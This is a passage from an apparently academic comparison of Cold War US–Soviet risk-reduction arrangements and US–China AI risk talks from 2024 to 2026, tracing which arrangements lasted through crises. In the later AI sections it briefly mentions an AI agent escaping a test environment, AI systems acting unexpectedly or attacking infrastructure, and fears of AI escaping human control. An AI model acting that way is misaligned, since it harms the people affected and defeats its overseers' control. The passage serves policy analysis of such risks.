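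## Comparing arrangements that lasted with those that failed

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the best-documented survivor of the Cold War, but studying only survivors cannot show why arrangements survive. Suppose two rivals make 20 arrangements. A specialised agency runs 16 of them, and nobody in particular runs the other 4. If 4 of the 16 and 1 of the 4 last, the survival rate is a quarter in both groups. A scholar who studies only the 5 survivors will find an agency behind 4 of them and may wrongly conclude that agencies protect arrangements.

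Failures are therefore as important as successes. Four useful failures from the same period as the naval agreement are the Basic Principles of 1972, the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War of 1973, the SALT II treaty of 1979, and the missile talks that Soviet delegates left in late 1983.

### Promises of restraint

Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles at the Moscow summit on 29 May 1972, four days after the naval agreement. They promised to avoid military confrontations, to exercise restraint and not to seek advantage at each other's expense. In June 1973 they added the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which obliges both governments to consult urgently if their relations risk a nuclear conflict.

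War in the Middle East tested both documents that October. Soviet leaders learned of the Egyptian and Syrian attack a few days beforehand and flew their advisers' families home, but did not plainly warn Washington. Near the end of the war, Brezhnev wrote that the Soviet Union might have to act alone to enforce the ceasefire. The United States put its forces on worldwide alert before replying.

Each side could accuse the other of breaking its word, and each could answer the charge. Brezhnev had warned Nixon in June that war was likely, and Kissinger had flown to Moscow on 20 October to negotiate the ceasefire, which looks very much like urgent consultation. The two sides had never settled what counted as seeking an advantage in the Middle East. That is a worse problem than what game theorists call noise, where one side misperceives what the other did. A captain can be mistaken about whether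 a Soviet crew aimed a gun at his ship, but both navies know what aiming a gun means.

Saradzhyan (2020), in *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?*, lists the 1973 agreement as still in force and of unlimited duration. In legal terms, it has lasted as well as the naval agreement, but it had little visible effect in the first crisis it was meant for.

### SALT II

The SALT II treaty limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling later to 2,250. Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. In January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the treaty never came into force. The treaty was already in trouble before the invasion, and its supporters may never have had the 67 votes they needed, so its failure is not a clear case of issue linkage.

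The United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to the SALT II limits even after the treaty was unlikely to be ratified, until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. He had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1982 he said that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Both countries retired older submarines to make room for new missiles.

The limits on nuclear forces were a nearly pure case of specific reciprocity. Satellites let each side count the other's launchers, and each could answer a build-up with one of its own. The limits covered the size of the two nuclear forces, which was neither a technical nor a marginal subject, and no single agency could have kept them going by itself. Self-interest also helped, because American planners believed the Soviets could add warheads faster than the United States could if the limits disappeared.

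### The winter of 1983–84

In the autumn of 1983 the superpowers were holding separate talks in Geneva on medium-range missiles in Europe and on long-range forces. In August they had also begun talks on adding a facsimile link to the hotline.

On 23 November 1983, the day after West Germany's parliament voted to accept new American missiles, the Soviet delegates left the talks on medium-range missiles. On 8 December they ended the round on long-range forces without setting a date for the next. Neither negotiation resumed until March 1985. But the hotline talks resumed in Washington in January 1984, and the two governments signed an agreement to upgrade the hotline on 17 July, two months after the Soviet Union announced a boycott of the Los Angeles Olympics.

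The difference in what the negotiators were discussing must explain why one negotiation stopped for more than a year and the other paused for a few months. Both involved the same governments during the same crisis, so a general Soviet refusal to deal with Reagan on nuclear matters cannot account for the different outcomes.

A clearer hotline gave neither side an advantage, whereas any limit chosen in the missile talks would help one side. For example, Soviet negotiators wanted to count British and French missiles, which would have left little or no room for new American ones. Good personal relations between experts did not overcome this problem. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it.

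This contrast shows that one arrangement can be insulated while another is not, but it does little to show which of the four explanations is right, because all of them can account for it. A regime theorist would expect the hotline to fare better because both governments wanted it to work, whereas they disagreed about which missiles were a threat. A functionalist would add that connecting facsimile machines was an engineering problem. The officials handling the hotline also had a small job that no powerful opponent was trying to stop. Finally, the Soviets walked out of missile talks in response to missiles, so specific reciprocity gave Moscow no reason to retaliate by disrupting the hotline.

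### Scoring the cases

Comparing all eight cases requires a rough test for each explanation. A case gets a "yes" for security-regime theory if the two sides share a fear and expect restraint from each other, and for functionalism if the technical work favours neither side. It gets a "yes" for bureaucratic politics if an agency in each capital can continue without new approval, and for tit-for-tat if the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and each can see and answer the other's breaches.

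| Case | Security regime | Functionalism | Bureaucratic politics | Tit-for-tat | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a break in 1985 |
| Risk-reduction centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Launch notification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Basic Principles, 1972 | No | No | No | No | No |
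| Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | Partly | No | No | No | In law only |
| SALT II, 1979 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Limits only, to 1986 |
| Missile talks, 1981–83 | No | No | No | Partly | No |

Some of these marks are debatable. The hotline gets "partly" for tit-for-tat because operators exchange test messages every hour, so each side would quickly notice if the other stopped maintaining the line. But leaders use it too rarely for either side to count on punishing a misleading message the next time they use it.

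Functionalism's predictions match the outcomes in all eight cases. The chance of picking the four survivors at random would be 1 in 70. That figure overstates the evidence, because the cases are not independent. For example, launch notices travel through the risk-reduction centres, and the same leaders signed the Basic Principles and the 1973 agreement within thirteen months. Anyone filling in the table also knows how the cases ended, and may call a subject technical because nobody fought over it.

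Bureaucratic politics fits the cases almost as well. The two explanations usually predict the same result because governments tend to give technical jobs to specialised agencies. Half the rows don't help in choosing among the four theories, because the naval agreement, the centres and launch notification meet every condition and the Basic Principles meet none.

The 1973 agreement and SALT II are more informative. Both governments feared a nuclear war in 1973, but that fear did not make the agreement work, because its rules were too imprecise to guide them. SALT II suggests that reciprocity can preserve restraint for several years, even on a highly political subject, if what is limited is easy to count. This is the best evidence in the table for tit-for-tat, but it concerns limits on forces, which risk-reduction arrangements do not impose.

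### George, Farley and Dallin, and Weber

The fullest comparison from the period is *U.S.–Soviet Security Cooperation* (1988), edited by Alexander George, Philip Farley and Alexander Dallin, which covers failures as well as successes. It finds that the incentive to cooperate varied by issue and was strongest where each government thought its own security depended closely on the other's conduct and where both wanted much the same thing. The superpowers therefore cooperated issue by issue, and the general code of conduct they tried, the Basic Principles, did not work. George thought it was partly a false agreement because the two sides had signed the same words while expecting different things. Soviet leaders valued being recognized as equals of the United States, while the Americans hoped for Soviet restraint in the Third World.

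This is close to Nye's view that regimes existed in parts of a hostile relationship, and the table supports it. It is hard to know beforehand whether both sides want the same thing. The Americans and Soviets appeared to agree in May 1972, and their difference became obvious only when they had to apply the wording during a war.

Steve Weber's *Cooperation and Discord in U.S.–Soviet Arms Control* (1991) paid more attention to how governments bargained, extending Axelrod's work to three cases: missile defences, missiles carrying several warheads, and anti-satellite weapons. Weber found that copying the other side was less effective than a strategy he called enhanced contingent restraint. A government using it holds back first, makes further restraint depend on the other side's, and threatens a stronger response if the other side goes ahead. Cooperation succeeded on missile defences, failed on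 multiple warheads and was limited on anti-satellite weapons.

Weber's argument may explain why reciprocity preserved the SALT II limits but not the missile talks. Reagan's promise on SALT II began with restraint, whereas NATO began with a threat, announcing in 1979 that it would deploy new missiles in 1983 unless negotiators reached a deal first. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to abolish these missiles, so the threat may have worked eventually. Weber's cases also concern weapons that each side wanted to build. A risk-reduction arrangement may need less skilful bargaining, because both sides already want to avoid accidents such as naval collisions.

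### Were the survivors just cheap?

A simpler explanation, though an incomplete one, is that nobody had much reason to end the arrangements that survived. The hotline was inexpensive, limited no weapons and had few opponents, and cutting it would have hurt the United States at least as much as the Soviet Union. This explains why Carter responded to the invasion of Afghanistan by restricting grain sales and boycotting the Olympics instead. But the Basic Principles and the 1973 agreement demanded even less, with no staff, equipment or limits on forces, and they still failed. Weinberger cancelled the dinners in 1985 as a political gesture, although they were inexpensive too. Moscow also turned down an American proposal for a separate link between the two defence ministries at about the time it accepted the hotline upgrade. Making few demands probably helps an arrangement survive, but both sides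 must also expect to lose something if it ends.

### From Crimea to the invasion of Ukraine

The risk-reduction centres and the launch-notification agreement did not face a severe test until 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. The US Navy stopped regular contact with its Russian counterpart, and Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, notes that Congress forbade military cooperation with Russia.

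The naval reviews continued regardless. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* records one in Moscow on 8 June 2016. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, told Stars and Stripes (2016) that the Americans had used it to tell the Russians that aggressive approaches were "just not helpful". The navies met again in Newport in 2017, in Moscow on 25 July 2018 (U.S. Navy), and in Washington on 18 July 2019 (U.S. Navy, *INCSEA 2019 Statement*, 2019). They missed 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but U.S. Navy delegates returned to Moscow on 25 May 2021.

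Military conduct was much less orderly than the schedule. In April 2014 a Russian attack plane flew low over the deck of the destroyer USS *Donald Cook*. The commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet later described this in a film on state television as a deliberate show of resolve. According to Saradzhyan, when President Vladimir Putin was asked about it in the same film, he called it "hooliganism" by commanders who had not told him. Russian planes buzzed the *Donald Cook* again in April 2016, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane.

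Putin may have been distancing himself from something he welcomed. But if he was telling the truth, officers of the navy that ran the agreement broke its rules on their own initiative. Bureaucratic politics can explain why an agency would protect its arrangement from outsiders, but it is less useful for explaining an agency that values the meetings more than the rules.

Other encounters were ambiguous. In June 2019 the American cruiser *Chancellorsville* and a Russian destroyer came within about 50 metres of each other in the Philippine Sea, and each navy blamed the other. The review in Washington the following month gave officers from both navies a chance to compare accounts.

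Two working groups fared worse than the naval reviews. The two governments suspended a group on arms control and international security, set up in 2009, and another on cyber security, set up in 2013. The cyber group is the more revealing case because its work was technical and inexpensive, and officials had planned to exchange some of its messages over the link between the risk-reduction centres. The governments abandoned the cyber talks but kept the centres open for missile notifications.

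Both functionalism and the low-cost explanation would lead us to expect the cyber group to survive, but it did not. It was less than a year old when Russia took Crimea, so it had no long record of meetings and few officials had careers invested in it. Each government also suspected the other of carrying out the kind of attacks the group was meant to discuss. Regime theory and bureaucratic politics therefore explain the outcome better, although this case doesn't show which of the two is the better explanation.

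Hostility also did not stop the two militaries from making a new arrangement in 2015, when both air forces were operating over Syria. They agreed on safe distances between aircraft and set up a ground communications link in case radio contact between crews failed. Both sides could see the danger of a collision, as Jervis's conditions require, and American officers could protect their pilots without approving of Russia's intervention.

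### After February 2022

The naval reviews seem to have stopped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In May 2022 Winkler expected no celebration of the agreement's fiftieth anniversary, although delegates had toasted the fortieth in Washington. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman 2023) still listed the May 2021 consultation as the latest, and neither navy appears to have announced one since. Neither has publicly explained the gap, so it is unclear which side declined to meet.

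In 1980, by contrast, the navies met within five months of the invasion of Afghanistan. The difference may be partly that the war in Ukraine spread to the sea. Russia tried to blockade Ukrainian ports, and Turkey closed the straits into the Black Sea to Russian and Ukrainian warships unless they were returning to base. Regime theory predicts that an arrangement will be poorly insulated from a crisis that involves the activity its rules cover. The United States was also arming Ukraine in a war on Russia's border, which made an ordinary meeting of the US and Russian navies harder to defend in Washington and Moscow.

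Publicity had already reduced some of the privacy that the Cold War reviews relied on. In June 2021 Russian ships and aircraft confronted a British destroyer near Crimea. Anthony and colleagues note that officers could have held confidential talks under Britain's own incidents-at-sea agreement with Russia, but journalists were on board the destroyer. After a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, the two defence ministers discussed it by telephone the next day. Ministers are useful in an emergency, but the naval agreement was supposed to keep them out of routine incidents.

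The commitment to give notice of missile launches outlasted verification under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces. The treaty required inspections, data exchanges and frequent notices about where weapons were. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia stopped following the verification rules and attending the treaty's commission, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections. But Russia's foreign ministry said it would keep giving notice of launches under a separate 1988 agreement, and the United States exempted those notices from its countermeasures.

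This contrast separates the explanations better than the one from 1983–84. The same centres had handled notices under both agreements, so control by a particular agency cannot explain why some stopped and others continued. Tit-for-tat explains why the United States matched the Russian suspension, but not why Russia stopped one kind of notice and continued the other. The content of the notices probably made the difference. A notice of where missiles are based helps an opponent monitor them, whereas a notice of a test launch mainly prevents alarm, which benefits the launching country as much as its rival. Functionalism, regime theory and simple self-interest all fit this pattern.

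The centres also kept working during the war. In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. A Pentagon spokeswoman said Russia had given brief warning through nuclear risk-reduction channels, and the Kremlin's spokesman said the warning came 30 minutes before the launch. The 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range, so Russia was apparently not required to give the warning.

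### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to keep the treaty's central limits for another year. President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never replied before the deadline.

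By 11 February 2026 Russia was saying it would respect the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Associated Press (2026). Six days later Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said he knew of no informal agreement to observe them, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. Reagan's position on SALT II had been close to Russia's in 2026, but in the 1980s both governments publicly accepted conditional restraint, whereas in 2026 only Russia did.

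New START was the last of the major treaties limiting the two countries' forces. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) lists the earlier departures, including the American withdrawal in 2019 from the treaty on medium-range missiles. Hostility between Washington and Moscow was only one cause. In a 2021 brief for CSBA, a Washington research organisation, the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman argued that China, Pakistan and others had built missiles that the medium-range treaty barred Russia from having, which gave Moscow a reason to resent the treaty and eventually to break it. When a third country builds up its forces, keeping a limit on one's own can become more of a disadvantage, but giving notice of launches does not. This advantage of risk-reduction arrangements has little to do with any of the four explanations.

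The expiry of New START did not legally affect the 1988 notification agreement. In August 2026 the United States and more than 40 other countries called on all states with ballistic missiles to give a day's notice of launches. Lenta.ru's *Стала известна реакция России на предложение США сообщать о запусках ракет* (2026) reported on 22 August that Russia's foreign ministry had dismissed the proposal as unrealistic. The ministry also said the proposal was not addressed to Russia, which already took part in bilateral notification arrangements and in the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary international code on missile launches. Launch notification has therefore probably survived New START. But this latest official statement did not name the 1988 agreement or say when Russia had last sent a notice, so the December 2024 statement by Russia's missile commander remains the clearer evidence.

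Wider contacts have recovered only slightly. On the day New START expired, American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi agreed to restore the high-level military dialogue suspended in 2021. But in June Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there was still no full dialogue on strategic stability, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). In October he said only that Moscow was paying attention to American signals on arms control, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия следит за сигналами США по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков* (2026).

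That same month Russia proposed an agreement with Denmark on preventing incidents at sea and in the air above it. Denmark refused, according to Vedomosti's *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов в открытом море* (2026). Yet Anthony and colleagues counted twelve other NATO members that still had such agreements with Russia a year into the war in Ukraine. Denmark may have distrusted this particular offer, but the difference fits Keohane's claim that governments find it easier to keep an arrangement than to create one.

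## US–China talks on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had publicly confirmed two official meetings on AI risk, in May 2024 and September 2026. They had also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but there was no public sign that it was working. The official record is quite thin, and much of what journalists and scholars have written about the talks concerns plans and hopes.

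### Geneva and Lima

At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the first talks, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese delegation included officials from the foreign ministry, four other government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

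On the same day, Biden announced that he was raising the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent. In Geneva the Chinese delegates objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI. There was no second meeting.

Outside analysts have blamed the choice of delegates. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the delegations differed because Beijing saw the talks as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much as it had seen climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If so, the two governments disagreed from the start about separability, that is, whether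 to keep work on AI risk apart from the wider relationship.

Biden and Xi did reach one understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva meeting for this statement, but the meeting took place six months earlier and the leaders may have reached the understanding in some other way. The statement required little change from Washington, which had made the same commitment for its own forces in 2022. It also set up no meetings and gave neither side a way to check on the other.

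Trump had won the presidential election eleven days before the Lima meeting. On 2 December the outgoing administration tightened its controls on advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement, but withdrawing it would have gained them nothing.

### A halt without a crisis

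The dialogue lapsed after Trump took office in January 2025. A newspaper report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), quotes someone who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found that its members "didn't seem particularly interested". The Asia Society mainly blames the way the channel was staffed, and adds that the State Department post behind it also ended with the change of administration.

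The trade war is a less convincing explanation. American and Chinese tariffs on each other's goods both passed 100 per cent in April 2025, but the two governments agreed a truce in May, and Trump met Xi in South Korea that October. Officials kept meeting about trade throughout but did not resume the AI talks. If hostility had been the main obstacle, the truce should have made those talks easier to resume.

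It therefore seems more likely that the talks stopped because no one was left to run them than because of issue linkage. But an administration that wanted the talks could easily have appointed new people, so the lack of staff may have simply resulted from a lack of interest.

### The 2026 dialogue

In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a powerful new model that alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, these officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May. Regime theorists would expect a shared fear to lead to such talks, but the evidence that it did so here comes from unnamed officials.

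After the summit, both governments confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's confirmation, which did not include an agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models spreading to non-state actors. He expected them to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen. Export controls on AI chips also drew close attention at the summit. Researchers at Fudan University describe the speculation when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, boarded the president's plane at a refuelling stop in Alaska.

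Chinese scholars hoped for more than the governments had announced, though their views were not official policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, quoted by aisafetychina, suggested exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement addressed a similar danger with its rules on false radar warnings. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted the two sides to exchange safety-incident reports, but said China would not accept a risk framework that the United States had defined alone.

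Chinese officials said little about the talks beforehand. Asked on 7 September whether talks would take place that month, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in touch about AI, Phoenix Television reported. American expectations were modest. The consultant Paul Triolo predicted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that officials might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

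The talks took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which contains one sentence about AI. Four days later, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

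Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, establishes a China–US AI Dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and records an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House also announced the channel, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The ministry's other items include tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and the loan of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

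The two governments used different names for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while the Chinese list calls it AI. The difference may only reflect Trump's taste in words, but it could matter when officials define a reportable incident. A banking failure caused by a simple AI program might count under the Chinese term but not the American one.

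### The incident channel

In September the leaders had agreed only to create a channel. A week after the summit, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that the United States still planned to propose the system.

Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. This is the fullest official account of the agenda, but it comes from the US side, and the Chinese list mentions only "risks and benefits".

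EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel on 12 November as still under development. Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. By contrast, the 1963 hotline memorandum set out how the link would run. The American and Chinese governments may have settled these details privately, but outsiders have no grounds to treat the channel as operational.

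### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Relations were unusually warm. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed further tariff cuts and agreed to keep their trade truce. The same day they joined Vladimir Putin for a meeting that covered nuclear arms, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

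It is unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the two presidents did discuss AI. But the official Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), does not mention a session of the AI Dialogue or the incident channel. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump calls for more cooperation on "super intelligence" among other subjects. He Lifeng attended the meeting, so he and Bessent may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without announcing it.

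Trump and Xi wanted different kinds of cooperation. BigGo Finance reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global regulation of AI on the same day. Accepting a limited deal with China is consistent with rejecting worldwide rules, but Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

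On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima statement far beyond nuclear weapons, but the Chinese account does not include it. The wording is also vague, because an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute takes part in the decision but has little control over it.

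### Who runs the talks

Bessent and He Lifeng led the delegations in September, and neither government has announced replacements since. They don't seem to have published a list of delegates for the AI Dialogue itself. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn. Her reply suggests that the foreign ministry, which led the Chinese side in 2024, no longer runs the talks.

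Responsibility has therefore moved on both sides, from diplomats and White House security staff to officials who deal with each other mainly on trade. He Lifeng and Bessent are much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva and can settle more in the meetings themselves. But they also negotiate tariffs, so a tariff dispute would involve the same two men and the same meetings. The dialogue also has no visible technical staff of its own who could continue the work if the two men stopped meeting.

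### The new chip restrictions

Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to BigGo Finance. On 16 November, China News Service reported that Mao Ning had criticized exclusive "small circles" in AI after the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries. She also said the two governments were still in contact about the summit.

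There is no public evidence that the tighter restrictions disrupted the AI talks. The presidents met as planned, and the Chinese account of their meeting includes a warning about Taiwan but no complaint about chips. Bessent was still describing new understandings the next day. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. Analysts quoted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations.

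This is weak evidence of insulation. Beijing could not suspend a channel that was not yet working, and it had no publicly scheduled session of the dialogue to cancel. It may also have kept quiet to protect the tariff cuts, with the AI talks benefiting only as a side effect. A better test would be whether the next session goes ahead once the restrictions have begun to slow Chinese companies down.

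China has interrupted safety talks before. In August 2022, it cancelled talks between the Chinese and US militaries on safety at sea after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024.

### How durable are the arrangements?

Legal survival, meetings, conduct and format give different answers for each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Still in force? | Meetings held? | Rules followed? | Format kept? |
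|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva dialogue, 2024 | Lapsed | One | No known rules | No |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Not withdrawn | None required | Outsiders cannot tell | Does not apply |
| AI Dialogue, 2026 | Yes, as a political commitment | One confirmed, November unclear | No known rules | Too early to judge |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Agreed, not known to work | None announced | Cannot yet judge | Cannot yet judge |

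The 2024 dialogue failed by the clearest measure, which is whether the two sides kept meeting. The Geneva and New York sessions were 28 months apart, and officials changed almost everything about the dialogue's format before they met again. The 2026 dialogue is too new to judge this way.

Even the legal test is hard to apply. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the September summit ended, noted that the presidents had made no formal AI agreement. Without a published treaty, neither government has to give notice before withdrawing, and either can let the commitments lapse without saying so.

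It is too early to judge how the two governments will act under the 2026 arrangements. As with the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, a quiet first year would be hard to interpret, and here it could also mean that the channel was still unfinished. The arrangements have existed only while tensions have been lower, so they have not faced the kind of crisis that tested the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

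## What each explanation predicts for a narrow AI safety arrangement

Suppose the United States and China finish the incident channel they agreed to create in September 2026 and add a yearly technical review. Each government would promptly tell the other about a serious AI incident that might affect it, and specialists would meet once a year to discuss the notices. The channel would not limit what either country builds. Neither government has announced a yearly review, but with one, the example has the same two parts as the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

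Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, suggest a workable definition of a serious incident: a single event in which an AI system fails, falls into the wrong hands or does something unexpected, and the danger to life or property needs an urgent, large-scale response. Their examples include someone stealing a powerful model and spreading it across the world's networks, and a hijacked system attacking infrastructure in several countries.

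For this channel, unlike the Cold War cases, it is possible to write down the four predictions before anyone knows the outcome.

### How AI incidents differ from incidents at sea

The naval agreement is a popular model for AI agreements. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) notes that an American commission on AI proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, and that a senior colonel in the Chinese army has praised the 1972 original. But copying its procedures would not be enough. According to a 2023 U.S. Naval Institute article, the American and Chinese armed forces already had understandings containing the mechanisms that made the US–Soviet agreement work. China still cancelled their maritime safety talks in 2022.

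Governments command their warships, but private companies run the most advanced AI systems, so an official can report an AI accident to the other country only if the company noticed it and told the government. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) therefore recommends requiring companies to report harmful incidents, and Karson and Koh consider both countries' reporting systems underdeveloped. If companies noticed 80 per cent of serious incidents and reported half of those, their government would hear about only 40 per cent, and even a completely honest government could not warn its rival about the other 60 per cent.

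AI capability is also what the United States and China are competing for. A company that explains how its AI agent escaped from a test environment may give a rival's hackers a method they can use, whereas a Soviet admiral who explained why his pilot had flown too low did not make the US Navy any stronger. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, put China eight months behind the United States and argued that its leaders worried more about that gap than about terrorists misusing AI.

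When two ships nearly collide, both crews know it happened and who was there. When an AI agent breaks into a power company's network, investigators may not know whether a government sent it, criminals hijacked it or it malfunctioned. Xiao (2026) warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a distrustful government may have too little time to tell a failure from an attack. Another government's assurance that the incident was an accident would be most useful then, but also hardest to believe. Even the naval rules do not fully cover machines without crews. According to *Uncrewed but Confident* in War on the Rocks, when a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone and flew across its path, those actions would have broken the 1972 agreement only if the drone had carried a crew.

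The Cold War record can still be useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

### Shared fear

Security-regime theory predicts that an AI safety channel will be insulated from a crisis if both governments fear uncontrolled AI, each believes the other does too, and the channel keeps supplying information during the crisis.

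There is some documentary evidence of shared concern. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents collected in April 2024 and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they finished the work before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of the main American documents. And some of the strongest overlap was on telling users enough about AI systems, which is very different from a shared fear of catastrophe.

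China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Karson and Koh note that Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. In June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging companies to give the government up to 30 days to test powerful models before release. Yet *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. The two governments therefore seem to agree most about criminals and terrorists misusing AI, and less about AI escaping human control.

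It is less clear that each government believes the other is afraid. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders lack the sense of responsibility that the Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders, who agreed on the hotline within a year. Xiao, in turn, complains that Washington talks about shared risks while treating China's AI development as a strategic threat. Both writers may underestimate the other government's fear, but their doubts suggest that neither side takes it for granted.

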